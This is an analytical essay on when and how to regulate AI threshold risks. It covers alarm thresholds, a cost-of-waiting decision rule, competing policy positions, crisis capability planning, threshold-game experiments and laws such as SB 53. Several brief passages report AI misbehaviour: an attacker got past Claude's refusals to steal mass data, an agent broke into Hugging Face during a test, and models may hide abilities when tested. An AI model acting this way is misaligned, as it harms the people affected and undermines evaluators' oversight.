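Regulation must also specify who judges whether a system has reached the alarm threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether an AI company was following its own safety policy, and that a company could declare very weak standards. Toh and Jain consider self-assessment fast but unverified, and thresholds set in law authoritative but slow and coarse. They prefer independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes.

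Independent evaluators still depend on developers for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Without it, outsiders cannot repeat most of METR's reasoning.

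### A threshold met on expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own thresholds before observing the progress the threshold describes. Zinner traces the decision in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), using the documents the company filed before selling shares to the public. The threshold concerns the pace of AI research, not hacking, and a company meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

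Anthropic's earlier filings help explain why it would act on a forecast. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. Test scores are slow to reveal a change of pace because they measure finished models, which are based on research done months earlier. In the alarm formula, waiting for the scores lengthens the time before anyone notices. An alarm that responds to expected progress removes some of that delay without lowering the line.

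The observed figures were also close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the report's numbers and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. With measurements this uncertain, a rule that required proof of a doubling could easily have delayed the decision by months.

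Anthropic's policy calls for more safeguards once the threshold is met. The company plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search those records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment. The policy separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

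Forecasts are harder to audit than test scores, and Anthropic has published little about its own. Zinner points out that Anthropic does not say in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR could not share some material, including forecasts for future models. When forecasts are this hard to check, a company could also misuse them by predicting slow progress whenever a threshold would be inconvenient. Anthropic could publish digital fingerprints of dated forecasts, as it already does for software flaws, so that outsiders could check them later.

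## Deciding how much to prepare before there is evidence of harm

An alarm determines when preparation should start, but not how much is justified. Regulators usually decide that using the principle of proportionality, which has two meanings. In law and policy generally, it means that the burden of a measure should match the risk. In financial supervision, it also means that the demands on a firm should match its size and complexity. Both are hard to apply to a threshold risk.

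### Two kinds of proportionality

A regulator who matches the burden to the harm seen so far will ask for almost nothing until the technology reaches the danger threshold, and then for a great deal at once. Matching the burden to expected harm avoids this but requires a forecast, which the firms that would bear the burden can dispute. Some official methods exclude such risks from the start. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, along with any that assessors consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. If a response takes three years to prepare, assessors who look only two years ahead will consider the risk a year too late.

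In its 2024 case for regulation, Anthropic tied the regulatory burden on a model to its capabilities instead of to harm it has caused, as the company's own if-then commitments do. Models that tests show to be incapable of catastrophic harm face no further delay. Anthropic calls this approach proportionate, and a regulator could use it before anyone has been hurt if the capability level that triggers action is set low enough.

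In a BIS paper, Crisanto and colleagues reviewed what financial authorities in 11 jurisdictions had done after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They found that supervisors still adjusted their demands to a firm's size, complexity, business model and risk profile. Australia's securities regulator, for example, told firms that their management of cyber risk should be proportionate to the size and nature of the business, but also demonstrably effective. Crisanto and colleagues add that every institution should meet a sound baseline of operational resilience, and that those relying more on frontier AI should face stronger requirements.

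A baseline makes sense because attackers can use a small firm to get into a system that large firms share. Suppose 100 small firms connect to the same payment network, and each has a 2% chance of a break-in during a year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. Halving every firm's risk lowers that only to 63%. Better security at small firms helps, but the network also needs defences that still work after a member is breached.

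Supervisors could also base their demands on a firm's connections. A software supplier with 40 employees may have access to hundreds of banks, and a much larger lender to none. Crisanto and colleagues warn that trouble at one cloud, software or AI provider could disrupt many firms in several countries, and they recommend mapping these dependencies. Supervisors could use such a map to identify small firms that deserve more attention than their size suggests.

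### A simple decision rule

Proportionality to a future risk can be made more precise by comparing the cost of preparing now with the expected cost of waiting. The comparison needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that the technology crosses the danger level within the planning period.
- q is the chance that, if it does, a warning comes early enough for a late response to work.
- C is the cost of preparing now.
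- D is the cost of preparing late, after the warning.
- L is the loss that preparation would avoid, which is less than the total damage if preparation is only partly effective.

Someone who waits pays nothing if the technology never crosses the line. If it does cross, they pay D when the warning comes in time and suffer L when it doesn't. Preparing now is therefore cheaper if:

C < p × (qD + (1 − q)L)

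Suppose there is a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, preparing now costs 5, preparing late costs 8, and the avoidable loss is 100, all in millions or billions of pounds. With a 90% chance of timely warning, waiting has an expected cost of 3.4 and is the better choice. With a 50% chance, waiting has an expected cost of 10.8, more than twice the cost of preparing now. The two options have the same expected cost when the chance of timely warning is about 82%.

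| Chance of timely warning (q) | Expected cost of waiting, if p is 20% | Chance of crossing (p) above which preparing now is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 63% |
| 90% | 3.4 | 29% |
| 50% | 10.8 | 9% |
| 20% | 16.3 | 6% |
| 0% | 20.0 | 5% |

A gradual risk belongs near the top of the table because its early harm provides warning. A threshold risk with the same probability and potential damage belongs further down. The two differ mainly in q, so people debating whether to prepare for a threshold risk should spend at least as much time on the chance of timely warning as on the chance that the danger is real.

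Decision-makers can easily set q too high by counting only whether the tests will detect the danger. They also have to act on the result and finish responding before the technology reaches the danger level. If tests give enough notice 90% of the time, and governments use that notice well 80% of the time, q is only 72%. In this example, that makes preparing now the better choice, even though the 90% figure alone seemed high enough to justify waiting.

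The same arithmetic gives the value of better warning. Each increase of ten percentage points in q saves p × 0.1 × (L − D), or about 1.8 in the example. A testing programme, a team of experts or a faster way of making rules is worth paying for if it raises q by ten points and costs less than 1.8.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats C as money spent once, which fits a bank that repairs its software. If the danger never comes, the bank has wasted some money but still has better software. A law can be much harder to undo. Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory systems tend to persist even when they work badly. Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his main concern was locking society into a bad arrangement and so causing the outcome everyone wanted to avoid.

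C should include the expected damage from such lock-in. If a rule costs 5 to introduce and has a 30% chance of doing lasting damage worth 20, its expected cost is 11. Waiting would then be slightly better even with a 50% chance of timely warning. The same forecast can therefore justify spending on defences and recruitment but not a law that would be hard to repeal.

Waiting can also produce knowledge, which may reduce the cost of a later response or show that none is needed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, which means scaling up a technology and watching the effects. Scaling up brings the benefits sooner but risks making a dangerous technology impossible to withdraw. In the paper's model, a company decides how fast to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad. The company tends to move too fast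 because it may ignore some of the harm to others, or stand to gain more than society does if things go well.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, under their assumptions, the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the technology may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as information arrives. A company that knows more than the regulator can still choose to go slower, which can only help society. Under a few further assumptions, the adaptive limit is also the only equally protective policy that a regulator would still want to carry out when the time came.

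The model is less helpful for choosing a particular cap on AI. It describes one company and a regulator that can enforce the limit, whereas AI has several leading companies in more than one country. Learning by doing also works poorly below the capability level at which AI becomes dangerous, because a small deployment of an AI system that cannot yet break into networks reveals little about one that can.

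Economists have found the same trade-off in climate policy. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping favour early action. The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in AI development when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. A month's pause is worth little if that research makes no progress.

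The common argument that waiting keeps options open holds only if a government will have the legal power, staff and time to act later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, repeats Adner and Levinthal's caution that a postponable decision is a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime and a meaningful choice when the time comes.

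No one can reliably estimate p either. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes OECD scenarios that range from a plateau in AI progress by 2030 to an acceleration. The OECD assigned them no probabilities and said that current evidence could not rule any of them out. But the decision rule requires only a judgement about whether p is above or below the break-even point. If two officials put the chance of crossing the threshold at 15% and 60%, but agree that the chance of timely warning is 50%, the break-even point is 9% and both should prepare now.

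### Ball's three beliefs

Ball made a careful case for waiting in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of very expensive AI models. The governor vetoed it that September. In *The Timing of AI Regulation* (Ball, 2024), he argued that early rules make sense only to someone who holds three beliefs at once:

- Models will leap from doing hardly any harm to enabling catastrophes, which the bill defined as damage of around $500 million.
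- Those models will be uncontrolled.
- Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

The second belief would hold if the first dangerous models were open from the start, if their makers kept them closed but controlled them poorly, if open developers soon copied them, or if a malicious group built its own. Ball considered the whole combination of beliefs very unlikely. He expected evidence of danger to lead to a better law, passed in Washington rather than in one state. He also worried that SB 1047 would set a precedent for regulating other technologies on speculation.

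In terms of the decision rule, Ball was claiming that q is high, and that C is higher than it looks because a law written in ignorance is likely to be bad. But an outcome that requires several conditions can still be likely enough to justify preparing for it. If each of the three beliefs had an independent 50% chance of being true, there would be a 12.5% chance that all three were true. With an avoidable loss of 100, the expected loss would be 12.5, well above a preparation cost of 5.

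Ball found the leap the most believable of the three, since the damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target's value than on the attacker's skill. Events in 2026 support him on capability, though anyone following the tests had some warning before Mythos Preview. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that models already had sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 made a notable jump in February 2026. Harm has not leapt in the same way. In November, Britain's NCSC reported a rise in attacks, but the rise came mostly from familiar methods.

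The belief about control has proved more accurate than Ball expected. The most dangerous models were not open at first, and Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview. Ball's point that companies can monitor the use of closed models also has some support. According to Crisanto and colleagues, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But the share of those users that it rated medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. In the attack on Mexican government agencies, Claude refused some requests, but the attacker got around the refusals for about seven weeks and took more than 150 gigabytes of data relating to as many as 195 million people.

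Open developers also caught up quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which is close to Mythos Preview, although this closeness does not prove that the model could cause a catastrophe. Ball had doubted that companies such as Meta and Mistral would release a model with catastrophic abilities once a closed one had shown the danger. A Californian law would have had little power over Z.ai. In the decision rule, L counts only the loss that a measure would avoid, so L is small for a law that cannot reach the source of the danger.

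Policymakers were clearly concerned. *Claude Mythos #2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting within days of the announcement. Financial authorities on several continents issued statements and letters over the following months, and in June the US government restricted foreign access to two new Anthropic models three days after their release. The government moved fast, as Ball had predicted it would when it felt threatened.

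Yet the case for early preparation holds even when a government is paying close attention, because responding can take longer than the warning time allows. Officials can call a meeting in a day, but they cannot install patches in thousands of organisations or train a team of specialists that quickly. It is not yet clear from the 2026 record whether the response came in time. No attack on the scale Ball described has followed, but that could be because defences improved quickly enough or because few capable attackers have yet tried.

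Ball's view shifted after Mythos. In April, he wrote in *New Sages Unrivalled* (Ball, 2026) that at least one American company had a tool that could damage critical infrastructure in every country, and that actors hostile to the United States would have the same capability "within a year or two". He still thought no clever regulatory scheme could stop the spread, so he wanted rapid work on cyber defence, more data centres to run the models that find flaws, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment to China.

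Ball also defended SB 53, a later Californian law that requires frontier developers to publish assessments of their models' risks. He argued that dangerous abilities will spread, so the public needs to know what developers see at the frontier so that everyone else can prepare. This is an argument for raising q at low cost. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball has announced that he is moving to OpenAI to build a policy team, so he has a stake in the outcome when he gives his later views on regulating such companies.

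### The precautionary case

Supporters of the precautionary principle start from the size of the possible loss. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) describe the principle as holding that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone prevention when serious harm is possible and delay could have irreversible consequences. The three law professors argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction.

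They concede that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it probable, and that lawyers still disagree about the principle's exact content. They argue that the risk is above zero and the loss would be enormous, which can justify preparation under the decision rule. If the avoidable loss is 10,000 instead of 100, and the chance of timely warning is 50%, spending 5 on preparation is worthwhile whenever the chance of crossing the threshold is above 0.1%.

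But the same arithmetic would justify almost any measure, including contradictory ones, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. Winter and Bullock object that restricting AI research in democracies might not reduce the danger if authoritarian states continued theirs. Powerful AI might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, in which case restricting it could increase the expected loss. They object less to milder versions of the principle, such as the European Union's, which weigh the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate.

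Other advocates of early rules focus on whether a warning would come in time. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that tests before a model's release may come too late. Users can discover dangerous abilities after release, and further training can remove safeguards for as little as $200. A sufficiently advanced model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. Even an unreleased model could leak or be stolen. The think tank therefore wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build, and to require safety guarantees before development begins.

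OpenAI's accident in July 2026 supports part of this argument, since the agent broke into Hugging Face during a test and one of the models behind it was unreleased. Requiring guarantees before development is harder. A developer cannot test a model that doesn't exist, and to stop Mythos Preview with a ban on building dangerous hacking models, regulators would have had to predict that its general coding skill would make it one.

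### The permissionless case

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, holds roughly the opposite view. Under what he calls "permissionless innovation", as Winter and Bullock summarise it, governments would enforce existing laws and help industry agree on voluntary standards, but would not require approval in advance. Its supporters believe that C is much higher than regulators realise, because nobody sees the benefits of a technology that a rule prevented. Winter and Bullock see some merit in this argument and cite nuclear power, where heavy regulation may have led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths by keeping dirtier power stations in use.

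They reply that the nuclear age still needed some new laws, since hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. They think people who oppose all AI regulation usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become very powerful. The dispute is then partly about p, the chance of crossing the threshold. Someone who puts p at 1% should reject preparations that cost 5 in the earlier example, even if there is no chance of warning.

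People concerned about cost can still support some preparation. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restrictions on access to powerful models have been excessive. The think tank says they concentrate power in a few Silicon Valley companies while governments and industry spend too little on strengthening infrastructure against attack. Stronger infrastructure is also useful whichever model an attacker has, and against attackers who use no AI.

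### Anthropic's case for targeted rules

Anthropic's 2024 proposal lies between these positions. The company asked for laws that would make developers publish safety policies with capability thresholds, publish risk evaluations of each new generation of models, and accept some check on whether their statements were true. It also wanted incentives for developers to adopt effective policies. It called for rules that were "as surgical as possible" and admitted that they would impose some burden.

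It offered evidence of rising capability, not of harm. On a test of fixing real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in October 2023 to 49% a year later. On the hardest part of a science exam, scores rose from 39% to 77% in under a year, close to human experts' 81%. This kind of evidence can show that p is rising before anyone is harmed. It is less useful for estimating L, because a model that fixes software faster could help defenders as much as attackers.

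Anthropic also made a claim about D, warning that if governments delayed, they might end up with "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress without preventing harm. Late preparation would then slow progress more than early preparation and prevent less harm. The claim is plausible, since lawmakers in a crisis have little time to consult. It also suits Anthropic, which already had a policy of the kind it was recommending and would find such rules easier to meet than its competitors would.

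If-then commitments require little of a company if the feared risk never appears, but the company may be unwilling to follow through if it does. Mengesha and colleagues report that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify. A company has good commercial reasons for such a condition, but a government that relied on the original promise would have overestimated how well it was protected.

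### Building the capacity to regulate

Winter and Bullock want governments to build the ability to regulate AI now and put off most binding restrictions until the need is clearer. They call this "radical optionality". It rests on four assumptions:

- AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did could arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what abilities, risks and benefits such systems will have.
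- A technology with major military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight will take years.

They recommend collecting information from developers, testing models, protecting whistleblowers, securing models against theft and hiring experts. Most of these measures would cost companies very little. They estimate that a reporting rule the US government proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The rule lapsed after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

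The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments would spend almost without limit on such measures, as long as the measures don't slow innovation. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth its cost because the stakes are so high. Like the precautionary principle, this argument depends mostly on a very large L. They avoid that principle's more drastic conclusions by treating lost innovation as a serious loss and public spending as a minor one. A finance ministry choosing between paying for AI experts and paying for hospital staff may not agree that the spending is minor.

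The decision rule supports a more modest version of their proposal. In the earlier example, a government with a 50% chance of timely warning faces an expected cost of 10.8 if it waits. If building capacity raises that chance to 90%, the expected cost falls to 3.4 plus the cost of the capacity. The investment is then better than waiting without it if it costs less than 7.4, and better than full preparation, which costs 5, if it costs less than about 1.6. But if capacity raises the chance only to 80%, the expected cost is 5.3 before counting the capacity itself, so full preparation would be better even if the capacity were free. Optionality is therefore a good substitute for preparation only when it makes a late response very likely to succeed.

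Britain's experience is a small test of early preparation. According to Crisanto and colleagues, its government set up an AI taskforce in 2023, which became AISI. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the institute already had the staff, test networks and access to evaluate the model, and it published results six days later. The European Commission plans to establish its own evaluation capacity, including for cyber security, in 2027. AISI's work shows that early spending can provide faster and more independent information, though it didn't give Britain any power over the model or patch anyone's software.

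Winter and Bullock also favour rules that can change as the technology does. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run of the model it was built on had apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have revised the definition of a covered model much faster than lawmakers could have passed a new bill. The drawback of this flexibility is that unelected officials make more of the decisions.

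They take seriously the objection that officials will look for reasons to use new powers, or that a government might turn those powers against its opponents. They therefore do not recommend a large expansion of emergency powers, and they rely on elected bodies to oversee the agencies. This makes abuse less likely, but it can also leave a government well informed but unable to act quickly. In Adner and Levinthal's terms, the government would have paid for an option without a credible right to use it.

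### What to buy when the future is unpredictable

A government that accepts the case for building capacity still has to decide what kind to build. The arrangements that suited Mythos Preview may not suit the next danger. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, points out that restricted release works unusually well for hacking because the people who receive the model can use it to patch the flaws it finds. Early access to a model that can design a dangerous virus would not protect people from infection in the same way.

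Preparing for the most likely danger can also fail. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus that people could pass on without symptoms, and the preparations proved ineffective. They propose asking what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, without first deciding which is most likely. Defence planners and emergency managers call this capability-based planning.

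The researchers tried the method on four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control over an AI system, an extreme concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid picking only familiar scenarios, they described each kind along three yes-or-no dimensions. For cyberattacks, these were whether someone intends the harm, whether many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The researchers looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations, preferring more severe ones when several fitted. An earlier American exercise had produced a skewed list of capabilities because 12 of its 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

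They then listed 65 things a government might need to do, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each capability and scenario, raters answered three questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

Raters also scored how effective the capability would be and how much harm it might do to others. Finally, the researchers compared several rules for setting priorities. One favoured capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects. Another counted only those that could change the course of a crisis, and another considered only the worst scenarios.

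Two broad capabilities, mobilising institutions and taking joint action with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that result holds up, governments could start on these before agreeing about how likely each danger is or how much risk to accept. The exception was the rule that counted only decisive measures, because coordination is useful in most crises but, by these ratings, seldom ends one. Mobilising institutions was rated decisive in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model.

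The pilot also suggests which capabilities a government needs to build in advance. In the loss-of-control scenarios, 62% of the pairs of capability and scenario involved a capability that the government would need and could not improvise, compared with 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. The lower figure for cyberattacks fits the experience of financial supervisors, who could build on existing rules for operational resilience. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, so a government missing only one might still fail.

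These results are very preliminary. The team's own members did the rating, and they covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Rating all 65 across 28 scenarios would need 1,820 assessments from each full set of raters. The agreement between priority rules is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the rules reuse the same scores for effectiveness and side effects, and counting scenarios favours broad capabilities over specialised ones. Mengesha and colleagues say that they treat the ranking as tentative and offer the pilot mainly as a demonstration of the method.

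The method identifies what a government should be able to do, but not when to fund that work or how much of it a particular country can already do. Answering those questions still requires an alarm level, an estimate of response time and an audit of existing staff and powers. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government start by naming the institution that would lead in each type of crisis and checking that this institution already has working contacts with AI developers, their suppliers and regulators in allied countries. Both measures need little new money.

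## Getting firms and governments to prepare in advance

It is easy to name an institution to lead in each type of crisis, but harder to get it and the firms it oversees to spend money on a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Deadlines and fines help only if someone can tell whether the preparation has been done.

### Why readiness is hard to enforce

Enforcement usually begins after harm has occurred. A safety inspector can point to an injured worker, and a court needs a claimant who has lost something. Before a technology reaches the dangerous capability level, there is no injured worker or claimant, and a firm can cite its clean record as proof that it did enough.

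Readiness is also hard to observe. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions, but a bank's ability to restore payments after an attack becomes visible only when something breaks. A written recovery plan looks much the same whether or not the staff could carry it out. If supervisors count policies, training hours and completed questionnaires, firms will produce more of them without necessarily being better prepared.

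A firm that looks for flaws in shared software gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a flaw in payment software used by 200 banks would cost each of them £5,000 on average, and finding and reporting it costs £100,000. Together the banks would gain £1 million from the search, but a bank that paid for it alone would lose £95,000. Aldasoro and colleagues want such searches coordinated because of this externality. They also note that most bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, are cutting their rewards now that AI models can find flaws. These cuts weaken one of the few private incentives to search other people's code.

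Preparation that works can look afterwards like a false alarm. If 100 dangers each have a 20% chance of arriving, and preparation prevents the harm nine times out of ten, then on average no harm follows in 98 cases. In 80 of those the danger never arrived, and in the other 18 the preparation prevented the harm. An official who spent the money wisely will therefore usually be unable to prove it, which is why people can still argue over whether the repairs for the year-2000 computer bug were needed. Testers could provide better evidence by attacking prepared and unprepared systems with the same tools.

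### Experiments on a shared catastrophe

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether fear of crossing a danger level is enough to make people cooperate when everyone would suffer from crossing it. In the experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played for cash in groups of ten.

Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which represented cuts in emissions. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players €0.05. Each player also had €20 that they could not spend on chips. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding.

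Each player went home with €32.50 if everyone bought 15 chips and €16 if nobody bought any. A player who expected the others to buy their share had good reason to do the same, since falling one chip short would cost €15. In some groups the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, but this made no significant difference. With a known threshold, groups avoided the loss 18 times out of 20. Both failures happened because one player bought far fewer chips than promised.

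In the other groups, a spinning wheel chose the threshold at random between 100 and 200 after everyone had paid. The players proposed higher targets than before, about 166 chips on average, but bought only 77 to 80. In 16 of 20 groups, the loss became certain. The other four still faced at least an 80% chance of the loss, and all four suffered it.

Once a group has 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to its buyer, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment. It is worth €2 to the ten players together. Each player therefore wants the others to buy it, a conflict between private and shared interest that economists call a prisoners' dilemma.

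Each chip removes more of the risk when the range is narrower, so it is more valuable. With these payoffs, an individual gains from buying a chip only if the range is no wider than about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested that prediction at five levels of uncertainty, with ten groups at each.

| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
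|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | none | 18% |

The remaining six groups in the 145–155 game had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The results in the top and bottom rows match those of 2012 exactly, so they probably shouldn't count as a second confirmation. But other researchers have found the same pattern. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) reports that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold and that uncertainty generally made outcomes worse.

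Knowledge of a threshold may improve as the danger comes closer. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay up to $4 a round towards prevention. If a group's total payments fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and after round five some of these groups received a warning that narrowed the range.

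Nine of the ten fully informed groups paid at least $120, the threshold used for comparison, as did three of the ten groups that got no warning. Four of ten paid that much after a warning that narrowed the threshold's possible range to $84–156, and seven of ten did after one that narrowed it to $108–132. With so few groups, the improvement after the narrower warning could be due to chance, but the amount groups paid did rise significantly. Even then, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although it would have cost each player just $22.

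### From climate talks to AI

The danger level for AI is much less certain than the thresholds these players faced. They failed even when the range was only 140 to 160, while METR's interval for the present ability of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, ran from under two hours to more than 20. Better measurement will narrow such ranges, but probably not to within a few per cent. Mengesha and colleagues draw the same parallel with climate talks, and point out that AI developers publish quite different thresholds and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

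Players facing an uncertain threshold used pledges to encourage others to pay, then paid less than they had pledged. AI companies would probably also do less than they promise. A company that announces a strict safety policy may mean it, but competitors who can't check have reason to be suspicious.

Other features of the game fit AI badly. Contributions add up, so one generous player can make up for one who gives little, but a single careless developer of dangerous models may be enough to cause harm. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of holding back, there is only a 59% chance that all of them will. Players also all lose equally when the group crosses the line, whereas the first AI company to cross it may earn a great deal while hospitals and banks suffer the attacks. Some states may want the capability for their own use.

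AI is easier in other respects. In the game, 149 chips were as useless as none when the threshold was 150, but a bank that fixes half its serious flaws is safer than one that fixes none, whatever its competitors do. Much defensive work therefore needs no global agreement. There are also few enough leading developers for a government to deal with each one directly. The stakes in the laboratory were about the price of a restaurant meal, so the experiments are better evidence of how incentives work than of what ministers would do.

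Barrett and Dannenberg propose attaching a penalty to something people can observe, instead of relying on fear of the catastrophe. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. A treaty on oil tankers used technical standards that became more valuable to each country as others adopted them. For AI, the equivalent is a written alarm level with a penalty for ignoring it. A firm can then know exactly which test result obliges it to act, even though nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an interim target halfway through the game modestly improved the chance of reaching the final one, which supports staged deadlines.

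### Published plans and incident reports

Most current rules require firms to produce documents, run tests or file reports, so that authorities can act before harm occurs. These rules differ in what they reveal and in the consequences for firms that ignore them.

| Instrument | What it makes visible | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, critical incidents | The state's emergency office receives the incident reports; its attorney general enforces the law | Up to $1 million per violation |
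| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incidents | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Frameworks, model reports, serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office, with some outside evaluators | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
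| EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Major incidents, supplier contracts, results of attack tests | Financial supervisors | National penalties for financial firms; daily penalties for critical suppliers |
| Bank of England stress test | How firms would respond to a disruption and recover | The Bank, using firms' data and workshops | None for a poor result |
| Liability | Internal records, once a lawsuit begins | Courts, and sometimes insurers beforehand | Damages, up to what the defendant can pay |
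| Powers to block or pause | Test results, if the decision depends on them | The authority that holds the power | Loss of the right to release or sell a model |

California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained an AI model with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, which matters because staff can often see whether a safeguard works when a regulator cannot.

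One of Ayobami's complaints in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) was that nothing compelled companies to keep the promises they had written for themselves. SB 53 addresses this, but each company still writes its own promises. Ayobami gives the example of Meta, whose framework required stronger safeguards only if a model had every capability needed to carry out a threat, while other developers might act when it had only some of them. A company can comply while committing itself to little, by setting its threshold high or describing its response vaguely. Ayobami proposes that regulators define the risk levels and specify the response to each. A company whose framework says it "may pause development if necessary" would then have to stop until particular safeguards were ready.

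Incident reports have a different weakness when a risk arrives suddenly, because the law may not require one until someone has been hurt. Under SB 53, stealing a model's parameters or losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk. A developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A report of a theft before anyone is hurt would be a more useful warning. OpenAI's accident in July, when an agent broke into Hugging Face, caused no reported injuries and might well have fallen outside the definition.

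New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

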